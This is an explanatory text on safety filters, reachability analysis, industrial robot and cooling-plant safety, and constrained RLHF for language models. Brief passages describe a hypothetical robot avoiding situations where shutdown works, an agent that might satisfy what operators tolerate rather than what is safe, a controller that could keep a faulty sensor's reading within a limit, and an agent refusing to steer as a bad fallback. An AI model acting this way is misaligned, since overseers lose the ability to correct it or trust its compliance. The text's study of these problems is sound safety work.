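Formally, $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies the rule. Designers can replace "no faster than $h$" with another limit, as long as it increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any sufficiently smooth controller that follows the rule keeps the system in the safe set.

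The distance $d$ alone would not work as $h$ here. The brake affects $d$ only by changing the speed, so the rate of change of $d$ doesn't depend on the current braking command. Ames and colleagues extend the method to such cases and apply it to a two-legged robot that has to place its feet on stepping stones.

A *safety filter* enforces the rule by making the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies it. When the rule requires braking at 6 m/s² or more, the filter raises a driver's braking from 2 to 6 but leaves braking at 7 unchanged. The driver could be a person, a handwritten program or a neural network, because the calculation uses only the car's state and the proposed action. The Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym instead change how a policy learns, to limit its average cost. The braking filter stops the car short of the wall on every approach, provided that the car behaves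 as the formula assumes.

### The same filter on a wet road

Now suppose that the road is wet and the car can brake at no more than 6 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s takes $400/12 = 33.3$ m, but the wall is 30 m away. The crash is already unavoidable, yet the filter still calculates with 8 m/s² and reports a margin of 5 m. At 20 m/s, its calculations compare with the true margin as follows:

| Distance to the wall | $h$ according to the filter | Least braking the filter demands | True $h$ on the wet road |
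|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 11.7 m |
| 35 m | 10 m | 4 m/s² | 1.7 m |
| 30 m | 5 m | 6 m/s² | −3.3 m |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² | −8.3 m |

When the car is 30 m from the wall, the filter initially commands braking at 6 m/s², the most the road allows. It soon commands harder braking than the car can deliver. The filter continues to classify the state as safe for 1.2 seconds from the 30 m mark, until the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 12.6 m/s. The car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s, about 23 km/h.

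Small errors are often less serious. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes a system slightly out of the safe set, the barrier rule drives it back in. This doesn't help the car, because when $h$ is below zero the rule requires more than full braking. At 20 m/s and $h = -1$, for example, it requires a deceleration of 8.4 m/s².

The theorem is still correct, but it applies to a car that can brake at 8 m/s². On the wet road, the car was outside the operating conditions for which the designer claims the guarantee. *Human-AI Safety* gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where these conditions include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. The car's designer could widen the conditions by assuming braking of 6 m/s² everywhere, but then a car traveling at 20 m/s would have to stay 33.3 m from the wall even on a dry road, where 25 m is enough.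 If the designer assumed 2 m/s² to cover ice, the car would have to stay 100 m away.

The car could also update the safe set during the drive. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, propose recalculating it from the current friction coefficient, since an outdated calculation gives "a stale safety guarantee". They have shown that recalculation is fast enough for small models but have not yet tested such a filter on a car. The car would also need an estimate of the friction before it brakes hard.

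### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The formula for $h$ was easy to find because full braking is this car's best manoeuvre. If the car can also swerve, the best manoeuvre depends on the state, and the designer may not know what it is. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the best manoeuvre together with the safe set.

The designer supplies a margin $\ell(s)$ for each state $s$, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. What matters for safety is the smallest margin that a policy ever reaches, and the *value function* is the best that any policy can achieve by this measure:

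$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

In the example $V$ is 5, the same as $h$. If $V$ is negative, no policy can avoid the failure set.

Computers find $V$ by relating each state to the next one, $s'$:

$$V(s) = \min\bigl\{\ell(s),\; \max_{\text{action}} V(s')\bigr\}$$

Suppose the car chooses an action once per second. After a second of full braking, it is 14 m from the wall, moving at 12 m/s, and needs 9 m to stop, so $V(s') = 5$. After a second without braking, it is 10 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and $V(s') = -15$. The better action gives 5, which is less than the current margin of 30, so $V(s) = 5$.

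The method can also handle uncertainty about the outside world. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbance, within set bounds, to do the most harm. The opponent may respond to every action. Wind doesn't do this, but for any action the system chooses, one of the possible winds is the worst. If the opponent can set the car's strongest braking anywhere between 6 and 8 m/s², it picks 6. The value is then −3.3, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. The worst-case calculation would have accounted for the wet road, but only because someone included it in the bounds.

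For a learning system, the equation for $V$ has a drawback, which is that it can have more than one solution. Suppose that no margin is below −100 and a learner starts with the guess that $V$ is −100 everywhere. The update then returns −100 everywhere, and the learner never improves. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, who apply the same tools to language-model agents, use a discounted version that standard reinforcement learning can solve:

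$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\ell(s),\; \max_{\text{action}} V(s')\bigr\}$$

Each update now multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the learner reaches the same solution from any starting guess. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 30, the guess of −100 becomes $3 - 90 = -87$ after one update.

Discounting can make a state look safer than it is. Suppose the current margin is 10, but every action leads to a permanent margin of −1, so the true value is −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value is $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.1$, which looks safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value is −0.89. Engineers therefore have reason to keep $\gamma$ close to 1 and to intervene before the value reaches zero.

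The classical alternative to learning is to divide the possible states into a grid and solve the equation for every cell. This gives a close approximation of $V$, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 31 points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 961 cells. Four variables need about 920,000, which Weekly and Bayen can solve in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. With 51 points per variable, the four-variable problem has 6.8 million cells and takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times too long for a robot that updates its commands 30 times a second. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint. At 31 points each, it needs about $8 \times 10^{20}$ cells, and solving them at the same speed per cell would take more than 400,000 years. Weekly and Bayen say their faster solver does not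 change the exponential growth.

Engineers can split some larger systems into smaller parts and solve each part separately. Bansal and colleagues report exact results from this approach for a quadrotor model with ten variables. They also summarize a hardware experiment in which a quadrotor trained with reinforcement learning under a reachability filter without crashing. The filter intervened when the safety calculation required it or when new measurements lowered confidence in that calculation. Safety Gym's robots did not achieve such safe exploration, but their algorithms started without the usable physical model that the quadrotor's engineers had.

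### Safe sets learned from camera images

Many household accidents are harder to describe than a collision. Nobody has a formula, for example, for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) taught a robot arm to avoid such spills using images from two cameras.

Their *latent safety filter* relies on a *world model*, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of the arm with an open bag of Skittles: 1,000 with random movements, 150 with careful lifts and 150 with spills. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier on these labels to identify the failure set. They then used reinforcement learning to solve the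 discounted equation inside the world model, so the arm didn't need to spill any more Skittles while learning. In use, the filter checks the proposed movement 15 times a second and switches to a learned fallback policy when the predicted value is too low.

To test the filter, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end, using demonstrations in which the opening was sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs and often lost most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of these it lost a single Skittle. A well-trained policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it worse.

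A simulation also compared the latent filter with constrained RL on a task where an arm had to pick up a block without knocking over its neighbours. A policy trained with a penalty for accidents knocked one over in 36 percent of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20 percent, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. A constrained method that limited the estimated risk had accidents in 28 percent of runs. With a stricter limit, it still had accidents in 22 percent and left the task unfinished in 70 percent. In one recorded accident, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

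The filter also worked with Skittles bags in other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognized the new bags as similar but the world model could not predict how they would move. They state that their system has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Engineers have no way to check this filter that is comparable to checking the braking formula on paper.

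Later filters cover new tasks or intervene differently. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure set at run time with a picture, such as one of objects swept into a forbidden part of the table. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) returns to the Skittles task with a barrier rule that corrects movements gradually instead of switching to the fallback at the last moment. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests obstacle avoidance on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

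### When the camera misses what matters

A filter also fails if its sensors don't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only a colour camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added thermal camera, it lifted the pan in time in every trial. A third version was trained to predict thermal images but used only the colour camera in operation. It also lifted the pan in time in every trial, but often earlier than necessary because it still couldn't measure the temperature.

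In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour-only world model predicted that a spill was unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. When Kim and colleagues made the filter more cautious, it allowed only 14 percent of pours from a full bottle but also blocked 82 percent of harmless pours from an empty one. With a touch sensor, it blocked 40 percent of the harmless pours at the same spill rate.

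Better monitoring can't always solve this. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves it with a system of two variables. The latent state includes only the first variable. The second grows by itself and makes the system less safe. If the second variable starts at zero, it stays at zero and the system remains safe. If it starts slightly above zero, the system becomes less and less safe, without limit. The filter receives the same latent state and issues the same commands in both cases. The world model predicts the latent state perfectly, so checking for prediction errors doesn't reveal the danger. If the hidden variable shrinks instead, a guarantee for the latent state can also hold for the real system, provided the filter keeps an extra margin.

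Even when the missing information is bounded, it can make the filter block safe states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. If it always errs on the side of caution, it blocks both.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

A guarantee that a system will never enter its failure set depends on five assumptions. Engineers can test all five for a car on a known road, whether or not they can do so for more general agents.

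1. The designer knows the dynamics, or at least a limit on the model's error. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tries to estimate that limit during use by comparing predictions with what happens next, and makes the filter more cautious when they differ.
2. The system measures its state accurately. If the car's sensor reads 30 m when the wall is 24 m away, the filter reports a margin of 5 m although the true one is −1 m.
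3. Disturbances stay within a stated bound. The guarantee covers the worst disturbance inside the bound and none outside it.
4. The failure set is stated, and it includes everything the system must avoid. The braking filter knows only about the wall, so it would brake just as hard with a lorry close behind. Learning the failure set from labelled images removes the need for a formula, but people still have to decide which outcomes count as failures. No proof about the filter can detect a misspecified failure set.
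5. A fallback works from every state in the safe set. For the car, this means that full braking must be available whenever the filter needs it. In the wax experiment, the colour-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate. Doing nothing is not always a safe fallback either. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed.

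## Factory robots and cooling plants: safety in industrial practice

The braking calculation has a close counterpart in factories, where robot arms work next to people. Engineers who install such arms follow ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpieces and the surrounding fences or sensors. The revision incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people.

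### A robot arm that shares its work cell

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing what could hurt someone, when and how badly, then reduce each risk. One analysis can't cover every arm of the same model, because handling hot metal bolts poses different risks from handling boxes of paper tissues. ISO (2025) therefore avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" in Part 2. Engineers can only develop and validate a collaborative *application*, meaning a particular robot with a particular job and workplace. Part 2 also applies only where the public has little or no access and the people near the robot are working adults. The table-clearing arm would fall outside it, because diners are members of the public.

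Each installation needs *safety functions*, such as stopping when somebody comes too close. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few of these and the 2025 edition requires more than 20. Functional safety also requires them to be reliable. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, whose author sits on ISO's robotics committee, gives the default reliability levels. An automatic protective stop needs performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The emergency stop needs only level c, which allows up to three. Engineers treat it as a backup because a person has to notice the danger and press the button. Designers can use a different level only after a more thorough risk assessment.

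In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure how far away a person is, and the robot slows down or stops if the person comes too close. The sensors may be outside the robot, as in the systems that Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

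Here $S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. $C$ is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, work through an example with a KUKA arm that moves at 2.5 m/s while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. Their results imply that the arm takes 0.5 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop. In that second the person covers 1.6 m. The arm moves $2.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ m before it reacts and 0.072 m while stopping. Without the last three terms, which Himmelsbach and colleagues leave out, the distance is

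$$S_p = 1.6 + 1.25 + 0.072 = 2.922 \text{ m}$$

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of this distance, so slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s still leaves almost 1.8 m. The example uses a cautious stopping time. An arm that slows evenly from 2.5 m/s within 7 cm stops in only about 0.06 seconds, which would reduce the distance to about 2.2 m. But as with the car on the wet road, the calculation protects people only while its assumptions hold. If someone runs at 2.5 m/s, the required distance is 3.822 m, and a system that assumes walking speed would allow 0.9 m too little.

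Having to keep people nearly three metres from the robot often interrupts work, so engineers look for ways to reduce the distance. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose dropping $S_h$ when a thermal camera shows that the approaching object is a transport vehicle, which would cut the distance to about 1.3 m. Their rule treats anything warmer than 24°C as a person. If the camera mistakes a hot motor for a person, the robot only slows down unnecessarily. Mistaking a person for a vehicle removes 1.6 m of protection, and one of the two cameras they tested could not reliably distinguish a person from an empty room at 2.5 m or more. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people, so that the robot can speed up when everyone is far enough away. Factories more often set a fixed robot speed based on the worst collision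 possible at that workplace.

*Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits how hard it can be. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. The brush against the diner's forearm would only push. The standard limits both force and pressure because the same force can do more damage through a smaller area. For example, a force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 20 square centimetres, but 50 newtons per square centimetre through an edge of 2 square centimetres.

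In September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of the standard under its machinery law. Manufacturers who follow the standard can now presume that their machines meet the safety requirements it covers. This process has limited independence because the manufacturers of most machines in the EU declare conformity themselves.

### Reinforcement learning in cooling plants

Google went beyond learned perception and let a learning system control equipment. In 2016 it had built a system that recommended settings for cooling its data centres, but operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the system could apply them itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the result. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system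 chooses the best settings that satisfy its safety constraints, rejecting any it has little confidence in. A local control system then checks the chosen settings against its own constraints, and operators can switch back to conventional rules at any time.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. A comparison with earlier years can't fully separate the system's effect from other changes at the data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence doesn't rule out ordinary predictive control.

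A later experiment is better documented. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar algorithm, BCOOLER, at two sites with the building-management company Trane. BCOOLER received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the energy used, with a minus sign. The protection had several layers:

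1. BCOOLER generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 rules, such as the permitted temperature range for a chiller.
2. Ten neural networks predicted what each combination would do to measured quantities over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discarded those likely to break any of 24 limits.
3. From the rest, it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Five percent of the time it tried a promising but uncertain one.
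4. The building's own management system checked the choice and could change it.
5. The plant's old rule-based controller took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action.
6. Luo's team and Trane could each disconnect BCOOLER at any time. Only Trane could reconnect it, by flipping a switch.

BCOOLER leaves a larger safety margin when the predictions of its ten networks differ more. It adds one standard deviation of the predictions to their average before checking the limit. For example, if the limit on water temperature is 7.2°C and the average prediction is 6.9°C, BCOOLER keeps the action when the standard deviation is 0.2°C, for a total of 7.1°C, but discards it when the standard deviation is 0.5°C, for a total of 7.4°C.

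This resembles a safety filter, but it looks only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 rules on settings, but not the 24 limits on measurements, because measurements also depended on things like the weather. BCOOLER kept within these limits about as often as the old controller did. Small violations were tolerable, so the team could have used penalties instead, but they found it very hard to get anyone to put a value on each violation. This difficulty supports the Safety Gym team's view that people find limits easier to state than penalties.

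Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old controller for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling demand, which is a much stronger test than a comparison with past years. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at a university and 13 percent less in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane had tuned the old controller beforehand, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low demand, and the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so savings might have been smaller in a hot summer.

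### What the plant managers could not write down

The managers could look at a situation and say whether something was wrong, but they could not list every rule in advance, which they had never needed to do. Some of the rules they wrote conflicted so badly that BCOOLER had no permitted action left. Others prevented it from taking actions that the old controller took routinely. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to find and relax these rules. Alignment researchers study the same specification problem, which arose here in a system whose only objective was to save electricity.

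Rules that are too strict are easy to notice because the system gets stuck or performs worse than the old one. A missing rule is harder to notice. People may discover it only when someone sees a recommendation they dislike, so the ability to disconnect BCOOLER without giving a technical reason was a useful safeguard.

Some faults did not come from a single broken part. Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from those in the rules, so a correct reading and a sensible rule could together produce a wrong decision. Checking each component for failures would miss this mismatch. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that many accidents happen this way. Leveson's systems approach treats safety as a control problem. Engineers identify which commands would be dangerous if they came at the wrong time, lasted too long or never came, then look for ways the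 whole system, including its operators and managers, could let that happen.

BCOOLER also learned to work around a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read about 1.1°C higher than the main sensor in the shared pipe, and the 7.2°C limit applied to the main sensor. BCOOLER set the chiller to 8.3°C, which gave 7.2°C at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues rightly count this as an improvement, since it saved energy within the limit. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same skill would have let BCOOLER keep that sensor's reading within the limit while the water was too warm.

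The team could not rely on prediction accuracy to tell whether a model was ready for use. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so a model could predict its data well while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for choosing settings. Luo and colleagues wrote down a few dozen relationships that cooling experts knew, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low, and tested whether each model reproduced them. They used the combined score as the main criterion for putting a new model into service, and accepted larger prediction errors on other measures.

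### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Cooling plants and robot cells are examples of *operational technology*, the computer systems that control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published advice on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document always uses "safety" to mean functional safety, which avoids the two research fields' confusion over the word. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can produce plausible but false information.

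CISA and its partners advise owners to limit how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should agree with the AI maker, the equipment supplier and the installer on who is responsible for what. The agencies also want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

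BCOOLER had the fallback and the switch three years earlier, but it applied settings without a person approving each one. Approving each one would have brought back the work that Google's operators wanted to avoid. The guidance acknowledges part of this difficulty, warning that false alarms can distract operators and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, which would make human oversight a weaker safeguard.

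### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Robot engineers can learn from machines already in use. ISO updated Part 2 with experience gained since 2011 and gave accident prevention organizations the chance to help draft it. Alignment researchers have a much shorter record of real incidents to draw on.

Factories also decide in advance who has to act. Under ISO 10218, the robot's manufacturer, the integrator who builds the work cell and the employer who uses it have separate roles, and Trane's operators knew that they were responsible for the switch. The manufacturer can also test the robot against a published standard. No comparable standard exists for checking whether a general-purpose model pursues the goals its developers intend. One reason, which Khlaaf gave, is that nobody has defined the model's operating conditions.

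But these arrangements depend on the task being narrow. BCOOLER could change only 12 settings within fixed ranges, and its managers still struggled to write 83 rules and limits for it.

Neither machine has a model of its supervisors' intentions. The separation formula treats a person as a body that approaches at a certain speed. BCOOLER's inputs were temperatures, flow rates and the state of the equipment, and none of its settings affected Trane's switch. Neither machine resembles Carey's faulty robot, which avoids situations where a shutdown command works. An agent that could predict its operators' reactions might learn to stay within what they would tolerate rather than what was safe.

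The switch was also useful because Trane could return to the rule-based controller, which already cooled the building adequately but used more electricity. A language-model agent halfway through an unfamiliar task often has no such backup.

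## Safe RLHF: a constrained method moved from robots to language models

A thermometer can measure the temperature in a cooling plant, but no sensor can measure how harmful a chatbot's answer is. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained RL to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a neural network trained on human judgments to estimate harmfulness. The estimate served as the cost. The researchers' group at Peking University builds tools for both fields. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, for example, also co-authored the robot benchmark Safety-Gymnasium.

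### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If someone asks a chatbot how to make methamphetamine, a full recipe is more helpful than a refusal but far more harmful. An annotator who has to pick the better answer must weigh helpfulness against harm, and nobody records how. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same group, therefore separates the two judgments. More than 70 crowdworkers checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and marked the pair safe only if none applied. They judged the question and answer together because a good answer can make the exchange harmless even when the question is dangerous. Then they ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons of each kind.

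Dai and colleagues report that annotators agreed more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69.0 and 66.5 percent of the time) than when asked for a single overall preference (61.7 percent). This gain may not be robust, because the BeaverTails annotators also ranked the two separately and agreed only 62.4 percent of the time on helpfulness and 60.9 percent on safety. They agreed 81.7 percent of the time on whether an answer was safe at all.

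### The constrained objective

The *reward model* learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer a score $R$, and training adjusts the scores so that the larger the gap between two answers, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. Because only the gaps matter, adding 100 to every score would fit the rankings equally well. The scores can therefore order two answers without showing whether either is good enough. A limit needs a fixed zero, so the *cost model* learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Training pushes its score $C$ above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. A cost of 2 corresponds to an estimated 88 percent chance that an answer is unsafe, and a cost of −2 to 12 percent.

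Dai and colleagues first wrote the strictest version of the problem, in which no answer to any prompt may have a cost above zero. They considered this too hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le -d$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot's policy and $d$ is a margin, which they set to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in later rounds. As in Safety Gym, a multiplier $\lambda$ turns the limit into a price. The chatbot trains on $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, while the multiplier follows the rule

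$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k (\bar C + d)$$

where $\bar C$ is a running average of the cost and $\alpha$ sets the speed. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$, an average cost of −1 is 2 above the limit, so the multiplier rises to about 1.08. An average cost of −5 would lower it to about 0.92.

The simpler alternative is to train on $R - \nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those of Safe RLHF. However, seven values are a coarse search, and a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should favour much the same answers. The multiplier is more practical because nobody has to find that value by trial and error, and because the weight on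 $C$ can fall once the chatbot is safe enough.

### The experiments of 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA model. It suited the experiment because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, the team collected and labeled answers, trained the reward and cost models on them, and used those models to train the chatbot. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that led the latest version to give harmful answers and added them to the prompt set.

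Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent for the final model, Beaver-v3. Ratings from direct comparisons imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer to Alpaca's about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness. These improvements are large, but Alpaca was a weak starting point. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the team's own attacks, so the results are weaker evidence that Beaver-v3 would resist new kinds of attack.

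### What changed on the way from robots to text

Safe RLHF showed that a system can learn its costs from human feedback, as the Safety Gym team had suggested. It kept the separate cost, the limit and the adaptive weight on that cost, but the cost was no longer a count of physical events. An average cost of −3 has no unit and doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers.

Costs below zero also weaken the limit. Safety Gym limited an average too, but a limit of zero there would have ruled out every unsafe step. In Safe RLHF, very safe answers can pay for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If one answer costs −10 and another costs 5, the average is −2.5 and the chatbot meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful.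 Their method, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so a safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. They compared it with the model that the Peking group had released:

| Model | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, yet the cost model classified more than 9 percent of its answers as unsafe. The two columns are not directly comparable because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts. But the order of the models is the same in both, which supports Peng and colleagues' criticism.

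A robot's action also changes where the robot is and what can happen next. In Safe RLHF, the state is only the text so far, each model scores the complete answer once, and the conversation ends after one turn. The method doesn't model what the reader does with the answer. It could miss a harmful plan that someone assembles from several answers that each look harmless. Dai and colleagues named longer conversations as future work.

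### When the cost model is wrong

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the answer was to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this answer as unsafe. It also scored as unsafe a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues partly blame the rankings. Five answers to one question produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push the score of the least safe of several harmless answers above zero, which marks it as unsafe.

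Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on safety labels alone and replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. People preferred the resulting chatbot in about 60 percent of comparisons. The limit still holds only on average, as they acknowledge, despite the word "certifiable", and their theorem assumes that training finds the best possible policy.

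Errors in the cost model can also distort the multiplier. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, with separate limits on harm and on refusals. One scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the multiplier for refusals kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3, although the true rate of excessive refusals was only 2 percent. The trained models gave harmful answers 7.6 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 8.9 percent for models trained without limits. A scorer that ranks answers well enough for training can still be useless for enforcing a limit. Luo's team could check one thermometer in a cooling plant against another, but checking a cost model requires more human judgments.

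Other successors strengthen the guarantee but leave the cost model's accuracy an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method meant to give high statistical confidence that the trained model meets the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to continuing interactions and proves that its algorithms converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) returns to safe exploration, requiring every policy that runs during training to meet the limits, including those that run only to collect feedback. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

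Training a chatbot for a new task can erode its earlier safety training. To address this, *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how often safety fails instead of how badly it fails on average. Its rule allows at most 5 percent of a set of safe answers to become more than about 10 percent less likely. The method treats the model's millions of adjustable parameters as the state and corrects any training update that would break the rule, using a control barrier condition, the same mathematics as in the braking filter. The guarantee assumes exact calculations, but real training uses small random samples of the data, so violations can still occur.

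### Constrained training of agents

Many language models are now trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt, scores each relative to the others, and divides the scores by their spread within the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that the obvious way to add a multiplier, combining reward and cost before dividing, fails. Suppose one answer in ten breaks a rule, so that the cost has a standard deviation of 0.3, while the reward has a standard deviation of 3. With equal weights, the cost has only a tenth of the reward's influence. Girgis and colleagues divide each by its own spread before combining them, so the multiplier has the intended effect. They tested this in a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning.

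*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that plays a family doctor. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests, and either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The costs include missed referrals, which the researchers check against real medical records, so this cost is a defined event rather than an estimate from a learned model. Of 201 test patients who needed a specialist, the untrained model failed to refer 89.6 percent. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 83.6 percent and constrained GRPO to 82.1 percent.

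The results of the two training methods differ by three patients. Constrained training also produced better diagnoses and fewer unnecessary referrals than ordinary GRPO, but Chen and colleagues rightly say that the agent remains far from clinically acceptable. They capped the multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and a capped multiplier can't enforce a limit if the agent still gains by breaking it when the multiplier is at its maximum.

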